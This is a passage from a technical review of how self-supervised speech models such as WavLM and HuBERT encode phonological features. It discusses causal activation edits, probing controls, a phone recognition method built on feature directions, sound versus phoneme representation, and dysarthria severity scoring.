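The tests so far measure activations without changing them, so they can show that nasals and stops lie in different places along a line, but not that the network uses this difference. A network might store nasality along one direction while activations along another also rise for nasals as a side effect. Both directions would encode nasality and separate nasals from stops in new phones and new speakers, even if the later layers used only the first. To find out which direction the network uses, a researcher has to change the activations along only one of them and see what happens to the output.

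Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, did this with a small network that repeats words given as phoneme symbols. They edited its internal state to replace one phoneme, for example to turn *ant* into *ast*, and checked whether the unchanged decoder then produced the new sequence. They got the best results when they rotated the phoneme's direction according to its position in the word. Measurements of the state had already suggested such a rotation, but only the edits could show that the decoder depends on it.

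### Editing a phone and turning it back into sound

In *[b] = [d]*, Choi and colleagues edited recorded speech in a similar way. They computed eight feature directions from TIMIT's training portion. Then they took an utterance from the test portion, picked a random phone in it and added a multiple of the direction $v$ to each of that phone's frames in the last layer of WavLM:

$$\tilde h_t=\begin{cases}h_t+\lambda v & \text{if frame } t \text{ belongs to the phone}\\ h_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

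They drew $\lambda$ at random between −5 and 5, and repeated the procedure for 3,000 utterances per direction. A $\lambda$ of 1 moves the phone by the average distance between the two sets, so adding the voicing direction once to a [p] should give something like a [b]. If the feature has a d′ of 3, a $\lambda$ of 5 moves the phone by 15 standard deviations, well beyond any natural example.

To hear the result, Choi and colleagues trained a vocoder, a network that generates a waveform from a more compact description of speech. They used a type called Vocos and trained it on 585 hours of English to turn WavLM's activations back into audio. They trained a second version on 1,300 hours of speech in 102 languages and used it to repeat the experiment on VoxAngeles, where the edited recordings came from languages that had not contributed to the directions. When $\lambda$ was 0, the measurements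 of the regenerated speech stayed very close to those of the original, so the vocoder adds little distortion.

Each feature has an acoustic measurement that should rise or fall with $\lambda$:

| Feature | Measurement | Expected sign |
|---|---|---|
| High | frequency of the first resonance (F1) | − |
| Low | F1 | + |
| Back | frequency of the second resonance (F2) | − |
| Round | F2 | − |
| Nasal | bandwidth of F1 | − |
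| Sonorant | ratio of periodic sound to noise | + |
| Strident | average frequency of the spectrum | + |
| Voicing | average frequency of the spectrum | − |

### What happened to the edited phones

All eight correlations had the sign shown in the table, and the results for VoxAngeles were almost the same. The measurements also kept moving in the same direction when $\lambda$ went beyond 1 or −1. General damage to the signal is therefore an unlikely explanation. If large edits only degraded the sound, $\lambda = 5$ and $\lambda = -5$ would have similar effects, and the correlation would be close to zero.

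The sign for nasality is negative, but it should be positive because nasality broadens the first resonance, as Choi and colleagues note in an appendix. The table may contain a mistake, or the negative sign may come from the comparison with other consonants. Stops and fricatives often have no clear first resonance, so the software may assign them a wider bandwidth than nasals. Either way, the bandwidth result is weak evidence that the direction controls nasality.

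The spectrograms are more convincing. Choi and colleagues applied the nasal direction to a [b] at seven values of $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ increased, the burst grew weaker and a low-frequency murmur appeared, as in [m]. With the strident direction, noise above 4,000 Hz replaced the burst.

Moving activations along the voicing direction changed the voice onset time of the [b], the delay between the release of a stop and the start of vocal fold vibration. Negative values of $\lambda$ lengthened this delay, as in an English [pʰ]. Positive values shortened it, and large positive values made voicing begin before the release, during the closure. The edit therefore changed timing within the phone as well as the balance of frequencies, even though it added the same vector to every frame.

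Moving [i] along the rounding direction lowered its resonances, giving it a quality that no English front vowel has. The edit also reproduced a difference between TIMIT and VoxAngeles. In TIMIT, rounded and unrounded vowels differ mostly in their second and third resonances, and the edit affected the first least. In VoxAngeles, they differ mostly in the first two, and the edit affected the third least. A direction thus reproduces whatever distinguished the two sets of vowels in the recordings, which for English includes backness.

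Choi and colleagues compared several measurements only for rounding. A fuller test would record every measurement for each of the eight directions. If the nasal direction changed the sound's periodicity as much as the sonorant direction did, the two would not give separate control. The matching signs are also not fully independent, because the high and low directions are nearly opposite and share one measurement.

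The effect levelled off for three features. Pushing a sonorant further towards sonorance changed it little, and voiced consonants and non-strident consonants showed similar limits. Choi and colleagues suggest that an already sonorant sound can't easily become more so. The vocoder may also respond less to activations unlike any in its training data.

### Graded or all-or-none

Voicing changed gradually in the edited sounds, although phonologists usually treat it as having two values. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models encode features as continuous scales.

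The average curves don't prove that individual phones change gradually. If each phone switched abruptly from voiceless to voiced at its own value of $\lambda$, with the switching points spread evenly between −2 and 2, a quarter of the phones would have switched by −1, half by 0 and three quarters by 1. The average would rise in a straight line even though no single phone changed gradually. The [b] spectrograms help because they show the voice onset moving earlier in a single phone as $\lambda$ rises.

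A second problem is that the edit creates the intermediate activations. Even if natural voiced and voiceless stops formed two tight clusters with nothing in between, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 would place a phone in the gap. A vocoder is a smooth function, so it would probably turn that phone into an intermediate sound. Unedited speech offers a better test, because English speakers vary a good deal in the voice onset time of [b]. A researcher could check whether [b] tokens with earlier voicing have higher projections on the voicing direction. If they do, the model encodes the degree of voicing in natural speech too.

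### Why the vocoder can't settle whether WavLM uses a direction

Choi and colleagues edited WavLM's last layer, so only the vocoder, a separate network, processed the change. The experiment shows that a direction contains information from which another network can produce the right sound. This is still more than a high d′ shows, because a direction that separated [ŋ] from [ɡ] only by the preceding vowel would not be expected to add a nasal murmur to [b].

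Both versions of the vocoder have the same design, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour may come from the vocoder. Repeating the test with a different kind of vocoder would help, as would adding random vectors of the same length.

Choi and colleagues compared WavLM with MFCCs. Directions computed from MFCCs had little or no effect on the sound. This is surprising because MFCCs are a linear transformation of the log spectrum, so adding the average MFCC difference between two sets of phones should shift the spectrum by roughly the average difference between them. Choi and colleagues point to how similar all the MFCC vectors are, but the vocoder may also have been poor at regenerating speech from MFCCs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that plain acoustic descriptions lack usable directions.

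The edit also leaves the surrounding frames unchanged. Choi and colleagues found in their work on phonetic context that the frames of a vowel before [p] contain a component for "the next phone is voiceless". After the edit, the consonant's frames indicate a [b], but the vowel's frames still indicate that a voiceless consonant follows. Moving the neighbouring frames along their own position-specific directions would remove this conflict and might give cleaner results at small values of $\lambda$.

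### Testing use inside the network

An edit can show whether a speech model uses a direction only if it is made before the last layer, so that the remaining layers process the edited activations. HuBERT and WavLM learned to predict the cluster labels of masked frames, so the edit's effect can be measured on those predictions.

English plurals would make a good test. The ending is [s] after the voiceless [t] of *cats* and [z] after the voiced [ɡ] of *dogs*. A researcher could mask the last consonant of *dogs* and subtract the voicing direction once from the frames of [ɡ] in a middle layer. The model's predictions for the masked consonant should then move from clusters typical of [z] towards clusters typical of [s]. If they do, and random directions of the same length and directions for unrelated features have no such effect, the later layers use the voicing direction.

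A failure would be harder to interpret, because earlier layers may already have passed information about the voicing of [ɡ] to the masked frames, and the vowel's frames contain it too. The researcher would need to try several layers and edit the frames around the [ɡ].

A complementary test removes the information instead of reversing it. If $w$ is the direction scaled to length one and $m$ is the midpoint of the two averages, the edit is

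$$h'=h-\big((h-m)\cdot w\big)\,w,$$

which puts every phone at the same point along the direction. The researcher then measures how much worse the model gets at its own task. Research on text models calls this approach amnesic probing, after *Amnesic Probing* (2020). It differs from what *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* did, which was to subtract phoneme information from activations the model had already produced, when no later layer could react.

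In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) show why random directions are an essential control. They removed grammatical information from BERT, a text model, along differences of means and measured how well it still predicted words. Its accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

| Information removed | Number of directions | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
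|---|---|---|---|
| Broad parts of speech | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relations | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |

An older method removes hundreds of directions. Using it to remove grammatical relations cut accuracy to 8.7%, but removing as many random directions cut it to 4.7%, so the drop was no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The effect of erasure also depends on the layer. *LEACE* (2023) erased parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time and found only mild effects up to layer 8 and the largest effect in layer 11.

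### Related edits to speech networks

There seems to be no published test of this kind for voicing or nasality in a frozen self-supervised speech model. The closest evidence comes from networks trained for other tasks or from edits to other kinds of information.

Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, edited the activations of two networks that transcribe speech as phonemes. They computed average activations for 16 languages. Then, in the later blocks of each network, they replaced the part of the activations that identifies the language with the average for another language. The networks lost 86 to 88% of their ability to recognise phonemes that only the original language has, but much less of their ability to recognise phonemes that both languages share. Moving the activations only along the line between the two languages' averages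 produced 97% of the effect, while a random edit of the same size did almost nothing. So a speech network can use a difference of means in its own computation. But these networks were trained on about 17,000 hours of transcribed speech, and the direction represented a language rather than a phonological feature.

An earlier experiment, in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to phonology. It used a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned to transcribe English. When a speaker said *thin packet* with an [m], as people often do before [p], the model transcribed the first word as "thin". With the same [m] in *thin leaflet*, it transcribed "thim". Pouw and colleagues copied the output of individual components in the first five layers from the *packet* run into the *leaflet* run, only at the frames around the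 [p] and the [l]. This changed "thim" to "thin", and copying the output for the whole word had no stronger effect. The model therefore uses information about the following consonant. Since [p] and [l] differ in several features, the swap doesn't show which of them matters, and the study traced only a few examples.

In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) switched off individual coordinates. In a model fine-tuned to identify speakers, removing the ones most active for female voices raised the error rate by 18.6 percentage points for women and 4.1 for men. For phones, they showed only that keeping the relevant coordinates helps when shrinking a model. They trained the model further after shrinking it, so the result doesn't show what the original network relied on.

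A direction can have a strong effect when it is added to a model's activations but a weak one in normal operation. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) studied models that answer questions about recordings, such as whether the speaker is asking something or sounds angry. The late layers clearly encoded the right category in 8 of 11 combinations of model and contrast, but in 7 of the 11, the models' answers reflected the tone of voice less than they reflected a written description of it. Adding a difference of means to the activations nevertheless shifted the answers as predicted. For speech models, edits should therefore stay within the natural range, with $\lambda$ between −1 and 1, and removing the direction should also make the model worse.

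In text models, one phonological direction does have a large effect. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examined the choice between *a* and *an*, which depends on the first sound of the next word. Moving activations along a single direction in the most responsive late layers of three models reversed 84 to 90% of the choices.

### Naming phones from their features

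Feature directions can be useful even if WavLM doesn't rely on them. In July 2026, *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* used them to find and name every phone in a recording. The method computes its directions from WavLM's last-layer activations at the centre frames of phones in TIMIT. It has a + and a − direction for each PanPhon feature, plus directions for silence and for the closure and release of stops.

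The method then scores every frame $h_t$ on every direction $v_i$:

$$m_{t,i}=\frac{4}{g_i}\,(h_t\cdot v_i-a_i).$$

Here $g_i$ is the gap between the average projections of the two sets, and $a_i$ is their midpoint. For every feature, an average phone with the property scores 2 and an average phone without it scores −2. The phonological activation map is the table of these scores over time.

To name a phone, the method first squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1, so that 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. For every phone in PanPhon, it averages the values for the properties that phone should have, and it picks the phone with the highest average. With only four features, a frame from a typical [m] would give these results:

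| Candidate | Nasality | Sonorance | Voicing | Labial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [m] | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| [n] | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| [b] | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| [p] | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.31 |

The method uses no gradient descent beyond WavLM's pre-training. The directions consist of about 47,000 numbers, whereas fine-tuning the whole model adjusts 316 million. Adding a phone that never occurred in the training data requires only its list of features.

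The method looks for phone boundaries where the map changes. It uses seven signals: three compare the scores of nearby frames, each at a different distance; three are based on what each frame encodes about the previous phone; and one comes from an ordinary spectrogram. It multiplies the signals, so a boundary needs support from all of them, and places boundaries at the peaks of the product. On TIMIT, the simplest signal, the difference between adjacent frames, scores 79.2 out of 100 alone, against 80.0 for all seven. The other signals help more on VoxAngeles, where they raise the score from 66.1 to 75.1.

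### Accuracy on new recordings

The study compared the method with versions of WavLM fine-tuned on the same three hours of TIMIT. One learned to identify the phone in each frame, and another to identify which frames were boundaries. The table gives boundary scores with a 20-millisecond tolerance.

| Method | TIMIT | Conversational English | Dysarthria collection, English | Dysarthria collection, Tamil | VoxAngeles | Thai |
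|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature directions | 80.0 | 76.3 | 72.2 | 60.3 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Fine-tuned to name phones | 89.6 | 80.5 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 63.0 | 74.1 |
| Fine-tuned to mark boundaries | 85.8 | 77.0 | 71.9 | 53.4 | 66.5 | 75.2 |

Fine-tuning works better on English like that in TIMIT, while feature directions work better on other languages and on the dysarthria collections. Their advantage over fine-tuning is largest on VoxAngeles and small for Thai and the English dysarthria collection. In Tamil, feature directions also beat the Montreal Forced Aligner, which scored 53.1 even with the correct transcript.

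The recognition results are weaker. The error measure counts wrong, missing and extra phones, and again penalises near misses less. Feature directions averaged 23.0 on three English collections and 28.9 on three collections from other languages. A version of WavLM fine-tuned to output phone sequences averaged 11.4 and 22.0, and had the lower error in all six collections. The fine-tuned model's errors rise much more sharply outside TIMIT, as the study emphasises, but they start from only 7.2 on TIMIT, compared with 22.9 for feature directions.

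The strongest argument for the method is that it needs little labelled speech. Cutting the training data from 4,620 utterances to 18 made almost no difference to either task. The fine-tuned models were trained on all three hours of speech, so these results don't show how well those models would perform with 18 utterances. Feature directions are still an attractive choice for a language with a minute of transcribed speech and no aligner.

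### Where the method fails

Most recognition errors come from misplaced boundaries. With hand-marked boundaries, the error falls from 22.9 to 11.1 on TIMIT and from 24.3 to 8.4 on VoxAngeles. On TIMIT, the method finds 73% of the true boundaries, and 86% of the boundaries it places are correct. It often misses boundaries between vowels, and it misses 45% of those at the edges of silences. It also splits 20% of stops and 22% of silences in two, but only 4% of vowels. Stops are easy to split because the change from closure to burst is as abrupt as many real boundaries.

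The remaining errors show how hard it is to combine many directions. If 20 features were each right 98% of the time, as at a d′ of 4.2, and their errors were independent, all 20 would be right for only 67% of phones. Choosing the closest phone corrects some of these errors, but PanPhon lists so many sounds that a result with one wrong feature often matches the features of another valid phone.

The method also does not account for how common each phone is, so it may choose a rare phone that fits the acoustic details slightly better than the ordinary English one. A filter can limit the choice to the phones of a known language, but the study leaves measuring its effect to future work.

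## Whether a direction tracks the sound or the phoneme

A direction that separates voiced from voiceless stops could track vocal fold vibration, a bundle of acoustic cues that includes the puff of air in an English [pʰ], or the category that makes *bat* and *pat* different words. All three usually group stops the same way, so a high d′ doesn't show which one the direction tracks. Some English stops are exceptions, such as the /p/ of *spat*, which has no puff of air and sounds much like the /b/ of *bat*.

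| Stop | Phoneme | Vocal folds vibrate while the lips are closed | Puff of air |
|---|---|---|---|
| *pat* | /p/ | no | yes |
| *spat* | /p/ | no | no |
| *bat*, after a pause | /b/ | often not | no |
| *about* | /b/ | usually | no |

The [p] of *spat* would lie near the [b] of *bat* if the direction follows the puff of air, and near the [p] of *pat* if it follows the phoneme. If the direction follows vocal fold vibration, the [b] of *about* should lie apart from the many tokens of *bat* that begin without vibration.

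### Dictionary labels and hand labels

The labels alone can determine whether a direction tracks the sound or the phoneme. A forced aligner takes its labels from a pronouncing dictionary, and a basic dictionary lists only phonemes. In their 2025 study of allophones (the different pronunciations of one phoneme), Choi and colleagues list four for English /t/. It has a puff of air in *tap* and none in *stop*, and it becomes a quick flap in *butter* and a catch in the throat in *kitten*. A basic dictionary lists /t/ in all four words.

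Dictionary labels put the flap in the voiceless set, although it is normally voiced. Suppose flaps make up a fifth of that set. The difference between the two sets' averages then contains only 0.8 of the vibration vector but all of the phoneme vector. A phonetician labelling by hand would move the flaps to the voiced set. If the sets were equally large before the move, the difference would then contain all of the vibration vector but only 0.83 of the phoneme vector. The direction therefore tilts towards the phoneme with dictionary labels and towards the sound with hand labels.

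However, hand labels only distinguish sounds that have different symbols. TIMIT's annotators marked flaps separately but used the same symbol for the stops in *pat* and *spat*. A voicing direction from TIMIT is therefore computed with both kinds of /p/ in the voiceless set, and its d′ can't be used to tell whether the model groups the stop in *spat* with the one in *pat* or the one in *bat*.

Speech models seem to distinguish allophones. Choi and colleagues took healthy speech with hand-marked boundaries, sorted each phoneme's vectors into 32 clusters, and measured how much a token's cluster revealed about the types of sound before and after it. Clusters from WavLM and XLS-R revealed more than those from MFCCs or mel spectrograms. But the recordings had no phonetic transcription, so the study used the neighbouring sounds as a proxy for the allophone. Since a frame also encodes its neighbours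 directly, the clusters could depend on them even if every /t/ sounded the same.

### Aspiration in *pat*, *spat* and *bat*

Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, built an early test around these stops. They used recordings of 26,793 words and 9,592 made-up words, which a single speaker had read one at a time. For each stop, they averaged the frames in every layer of HuBERT BASE. They then trained two linear classifiers on the same vectors:

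| Classifier | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Phonemic | stops as in *pat* and *spat* | stops as in *bat* |
| Phonetic | stops as in *pat* | stops as in *spat* and *bat* |

They did the same for /t/ and /d/ and for /k/ and /ɡ/, and averaged the results.

A classifier could reproduce the phonemic grouping without any information about phonemes, by calling a stop /p/ whenever it has a puff of air or follows an [s]. To prevent this, Martin and colleagues added a third class of sounds that also come between [s] and a vowel. The classifier had to separate all three classes, and its score was the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the three pairs of classes.

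Scores for both groupings rose from near chance to high within the first few convolutional layers. In the transformer layers, they were close to the maximum for both the standard HuBERT and a version trained on non-speech audio. An untrained HuBERT scored much lower in those layers, but still above chance.

Scores near the maximum can hide differences, so Martin and colleagues repeated the test with only the main directions of variation in each model. They used control tasks to choose how many directions to keep. The reduced vectors had to distinguish vowels from consonants and stressed from unstressed vowels, without revealing what kind of sound came four places away. This left 16 dimensions for the speech-trained and untrained models and 8 for the non-speech model. The speech-trained model now did best. In its late convolutional and early transformer layers, it scored higher on the phonemic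 grouping than on the phonetic one, but the phonetic scores rose relative to the phonemic ones in later layers.

Martin and colleagues attribute part of the linear classifier's success to high dimensionality, because even random weights spread the sounds out enough for it to separate some of them. They argue that training on speech produces a compact, less noisy version of the contrasts, which remains when only 16 dimensions are left. The comparison with the untrained network supports this, since both networks had 16 dimensions, but the comparison with the non-speech model is less fair because that model had half as many.

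Neither result shows that HuBERT encodes the phoneme, because the third class doesn't fully block the shortcut. Suppose a classifier gives /p/ one point for a puff of air and one for a preceding [s], always gives /b/ half a point, and gives the third class two points unless the sound is a lip stop. It then labels a lip stop /p/ if either cue is present and /b/ otherwise, without needing to detect the phoneme itself.

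| Sound | Points for /p/ | Points for /b/ | Points for the third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop of *pat* | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| stop of *spat* | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| stop of *bat* | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| [l] of *slat* | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The right class wins in every row, although the classifier uses only the sound itself and the sound before it.

The untrained network gives another reason for doubt, because it did better on the phonemic grouping than on the phonetic one even though random weights can't contain anything about English phonemes. The non-speech model showed the same pattern. Martin and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that this speaker's /p/ in words like *spat* may have differed from /b/ more than usual, and conclude that some confounds probably remain. Recordings from more speakers would test this explanation but would not remove the shortcut.

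### Missing stops in African American English

Sound and phoneme also differ when a speaker leaves a sound out. Many English speakers drop the last stop of words such as *test*, and this cluster reduction is a systematic feature of African American English. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) asked whether speech models still encode the missing stop. They tested wav2vec 2.0 BASE and the encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on transcribed audio, using recordings of 156 speakers from Washington, DC and Detroit.

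To label the data, Mojarad and Tang added reduced pronunciations, such as *test* without its final [t], to a dictionary. They then used the Montreal Forced Aligner to find which version fitted each recording better. They selected 6,760 tokens of seven clusters, and about half of the tokens were reduced. The classifiers had one hidden layer, and no speaker was in both the training and test data.

The first classifier distinguished reduced clusters from full ones, typically with 70 to 80% accuracy. To look for traces of the missing stop, Mojarad and Tang trained the second to tell /nt/ from /nd/ using only the [n] that remained in reduced words, then tested it on full clusters. Accuracy peaked at about 93.5% for wav2vec 2.0 and 95% for Whisper, around layer 9 in both. With shuffled labels, classifiers scored between 46 and 53%. Mojarad and Tang conclude that the models represent reduction as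 a graded variant of the full cluster rather than as a simple deletion.

Context could explain much of this. The models received whole utterances, and the study held out speakers but did not report holding out words. A classifier could therefore learn that the [n] of *want* belongs to /nt/ by recognising the word, or just the vowel before the [n]. Capping the number of tokens per word limits the influence of common words but doesn't prevent this. The control with shuffled labels doesn't rule it out either, because two tokens of *want* could get different labels in it.

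The first classifier can also use the following word, because speakers drop the stop more often before a consonant, as in *first place*, than before a vowel, as in *first area*. Mojarad and Tang found that the first consonant of a cluster was enough to predict reduction, and that accuracy rose as they included more of it. They take this as evidence of coarticulation, but the vector for that consonant can also contain information about the next word.

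The first classifier's modest accuracy is also only weak evidence that reduction is graded. If the aligner mislabelled a quarter of the tokens, a classifier that identified every reduction correctly would score only 75%. If the aligner missed some weak stops, some of the "reduced" words would contain a real [t] or [d].

A stricter test would hold out whole words and use pairs such as *tent* and *tend*, which have the same sounds before the final stop. The vowels could still differ in length, because English vowels are usually longer before voiced consonants. This difference would be a real trace of the missing stop, but it would already be in the recording. A spectral baseline would show how well the trace predicts the stop without the model.

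### When *clean* sounds like *cleam*

Pouw and colleagues had more control over the sound, because their speaker deliberately said [m] in phrases such as *clean pan*. They trained linear classifiers on TIMIT to tell /n/ from /m/, then applied them to this [m] in each layer of the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model from their *thin packet* experiment. When the model transcribed the word as "clean", the classifiers identified the consonant as [m] in the early and middle layers and as /n/ in the last layers. When it transcribed the word as "cleam", they identified it as [m] throughout.

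Pouw and colleagues sorted the recordings by the model's transcription, which is computed from its last layer, so the result for the last layers partly follows from the sorting. It is more informative that the early and middle layers tracked the sound even when the transcription was "clean". In the version without fine-tuning, the pattern was similar until the final layers, where the readings for the different conditions converged instead of separating. The clear shift from sound to phoneme therefore depends at least partly on training with transcriptions.

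### A direction that follows neither

A direction can also follow a regularity that is neither a sound nor a phoneme. In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) studied the English plural ending in *lips*, *dogs* and *dishes*. The ending matches the voicing of the sound before it, except after hissing sounds, where it is [ɪz]. The verb ending in *exists* and *gives* follows the same rule.

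They compared frozen wav2vec 2.0 BASE with a linear projection of its activations from 768 numbers to 32. They had trained the projection on 100 hours of speech with word labels, so that recordings of the same word would lie close together. The test was a word analogy, such as *shirts* − *shirt* + *cheese*, and the score was the position of the right answer, here *cheeses*, among 334,008 recorded words. The best score is 0, and random word pairs averaged 94,306. These are the scores in layer 8:

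| Word pairs in the analogy | wav2vec 2.0 | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Noun plurals, such as *shirt*, *shirts* | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Look-alikes of plurals, such as *though*, *those* | 76 | 8.4 |
| Verb forms, such as *own*, *owns* | 37 | 7.9 |
| Look-alikes of verb forms | 66 | 8.7 |

Even a score of 76 is within the top 0.03%, so both versions have a regular step from the short word to the long one. In plain wav2vec 2.0, the step usually worked less well when the sound of the ending changed, for example from *exists* to *daughters*. After the projection, the change made little difference, so the projection barely distinguishes /s/ from /z/ at the ends of these words, although they are separate phonemes in English.

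It still kept some information about the two sounds. Gauthier and colleagues took the step from *lip* to *lips*, added it to *bay*, and checked whether the result was closer to *bays* or *base*. A step that only added the [s] of *lips* would lead to *base*, but the result was usually closer to *bays*, which follows the rule for English endings. For most of the 35 sets of words they tried, the result was closer to the regular form every time. They conclude that the step follows the regular pattern that links words in English.

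All 35 regular forms ended in [z], so a general preference for [z] could produce the same result. Gauthier and colleagues reply that the same steps predicted words ending in [s] and [ɪz] about as well. The projection learned from word labels, which is the larger limitation for research on frozen models. The result shows that a linear readout can recover this pattern from wav2vec 2.0, but the model's own activations remained much more sensitive to the sound.

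### Accents and listeners' ratings

Accents provide the opposite case, in which the phoneme stays the same and the sound changes. *Probing for Phonology in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025) used telephone recordings of 349 native speakers of Hindi talking in English. Three American listeners had rated each speaker's accent. The study examined three sounds that such speakers often use:

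- a [v] with little friction, closer to [w]
- a tap in place of the American [ɹ]
- a [t] with the tongue curled back, called a retroflex stop

Linear classifiers predicted the accent rating from the vector for one of these sounds. Their F1 scores were 65 to 74 out of 100 with the best layers of WavLM and w2v-BERT 2.0, a related speech model, and 41 to 49 with MFCCs. The phoneme is the same whether the accent is mild or strong, so the vectors contain information beyond the phoneme.

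The study also measured how far each sound was from American and Indian English examples. A strong accent was more likely when the tap or retroflex stop was further from the American examples and closer to the Indian ones. The results for [v] were less consistent. With w2v-BERT 2.0, a greater distance from the American examples predicted a stronger accent in the middle and at the end of words, but a weaker one at the beginning.

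To find out which phonological features mattered, the study compared the coordinates the classifiers selected with feature probabilities from a separate program. Most of the features that distinguish the tap from the American [ɹ] were prominent, but the feature that distinguishes the retroflex stop from [t] was not. The study attributes this to American listeners barely hearing the difference between the stop and [t]. That is plausible, because the classifiers learned from listeners' ratings, and coordinates for a difference listeners ignore would do little to predict those ratings.

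These results don't show that the three sounds caused the ratings. Listeners rated 20 seconds of speech, and each vector can contain information about the speaker's voice and the surrounding sounds. A useful control would be a consonant that Hindi speakers pronounce much as Americans do, such as [m]. If its vector predicted the ratings equally well, the classifiers would be detecting the accent in general. The labels may also be wrong, because the aligner used an Indian English dictionary and could have labelled a speaker's American [t] as retroflex.

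### A partition that separates sound from phoneme

To separate the two, a partition needs tokens that sound alike but belong to different phonemes, and tokens that sound different but belong to the same phoneme. *Pat*, *spat* and *bat* provide both, but only *spat* has an [s] before the stop. The phrases *this pat*, *this bat* and *the spat* remove that difference, because the stop follows [s] and precedes the same vowel in all three.

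A researcher can then compute the direction from *this bat* to *this pat* and project the stop of *the spat* onto it, without training a new classifier. This matters because a classifier that has seen *spat* can learn a special rule for it, as in the points table. Suppose the difference between *pat* and *bat* consists of a vector for the sound and an orthogonal vector for the phoneme. With *bat* at 0 and *pat* at 1, the expected position of *spat* is

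$$\frac{\|v_{\text{phoneme}}\|^2}{\|v_{\text{phoneme}}\|^2+\|v_{\text{sound}}\|^2}.$$

*Spat* will be at 0 if the model encodes only the sound and at 1 if it encodes only the phoneme. If the sound vector is twice as long as the phoneme vector, *spat* will be at 0.2. The stops of *spat* and *bat* may not sound exactly alike, so the spectral baseline needs the same test. A position of 0.2 in the model would be little evidence that it encodes the phoneme if MFCCs gave 0.2 as well.

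Comparing languages would avoid the need for matched phrases. For example, [p] and [pʰ] are separate phonemes in Hindi but not in English. A researcher could run the same recordings of both sounds through a model trained on English and one trained on Hindi. If the two models were trained on equal amounts of similar audio, a higher d′ in the Hindi model would suggest that the phonemes of the training language shape the direction.

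The closest existing evidence suggests the effect may be small. Gubian and colleagues found that their models, trained on four languages, encoded phones similarly, with only a modest advantage in the later layers when the training and test languages matched. But an average over all phones could hide a large effect on the few contrasts that only one of the languages uses.

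## Using fixed directions to score speakers with dysarthria

Clinical researchers keep the model and its feature directions fixed and use them to test the speaker rather than the model. Suppose healthy speakers' nasals and stops lie four standard deviations apart along the nasality direction, and a patient's lie only one apart. The model and the direction are the same for everyone, so the difference must come from the recordings or from the way a program cut them into phones. The patient may pronounce the two kinds of sound less distinctly, but a noisier room, a different reading task or badly placed phone boundaries can also reduce the separation (d′).

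Dysarthria reflects abnormal movements of the muscles used in speech (Leung, Christensen and Goetze, 2026, *Towards automating the Frenchay dysarthria assessment*). It affects about 170 in every 100,000 people in the United Kingdom. Its causes include Parkinson's disease, stroke, cerebral palsy (a movement disorder that begins in early childhood) and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. The accepted way to assess it is for a speech and language therapist to listen to the patient. An automatic score could help where therapists are scarce, and a separate score for each phonological feature might show which movements are failing.

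### From a recording to a profile

In their first study, from April 2026, Muller and colleagues averaged the frames of each aligned phone in the last layer of HuBERT BASE. They projected these vectors onto nine directions from healthy speakers of the same language, five for consonants and four for vowels. A speaker's profile consists of the nine d′ scores and three other measures. Two describe how similar the vectors of neighbouring phones are, and the third is the area of the triangle between the average vectors for [i], [a] and [u].

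The researchers then compared the scores with each speaker's severity, coded from 0 for healthy to 3 for severe. Where a collection reported intelligibility as a percentage, they counted 85 to 94% as mild, 70 to 84% as moderate and anything lower as severe. For the other collections, they kept the original grades. They measured the relation with Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if a higher d′ always goes with a lower severity and 0 if the two are unrelated.

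### Severity in 890 speakers

The first study covers 890 speakers of English, Spanish, Dutch, Mandarin and French. Across all the collections, the correlations with severity for the five consonant features ranged from −0.47 for manner to −0.55 for nasality. The correlations for the vowel features were weaker, at −0.30 to −0.40. The two measures of similarity between neighbouring phones had almost no overall correlation with severity, because they rose with severity in some collections and fell in others.

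The strength of the relation also varied widely between collections. Muller and colleagues combined eight collections in a meta-analysis and found average correlations between −0.50 and −0.56. But I², the share of variation between collections that chance in sampling speakers does not explain, was 87 to 92%. For nasality and manner, the range of correlations expected in a new collection included positive values.

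The group sizes help to interpret the individual results because most collections include healthy controls, so d′ could correlate with severity just by separating patients from controls, without ordering the patients. The fourth column below gives the average correlation if d′ put every control above every patient but ordered the patients at random. The last column gives the strongest possible correlation, which falls short of −1 because many speakers share a grade.

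| Collection | Speakers | Nasality d′ and severity | Patients separated from controls, but not ordered | Strongest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSC (Mandarin, cerebral palsy) | 56 | −0.92 | −0.79 | −0.94 |
| UA-Speech (English, cerebral palsy) | 28 | −0.79 | −0.81 | −0.92 |
| TORGO (English, cerebral palsy and ALS) | 15 | −0.74 | −0.80 | −0.94 |
| Neurovoz (Spanish, Parkinson's) | 111 | −0.51 | −0.84 | −0.89 |
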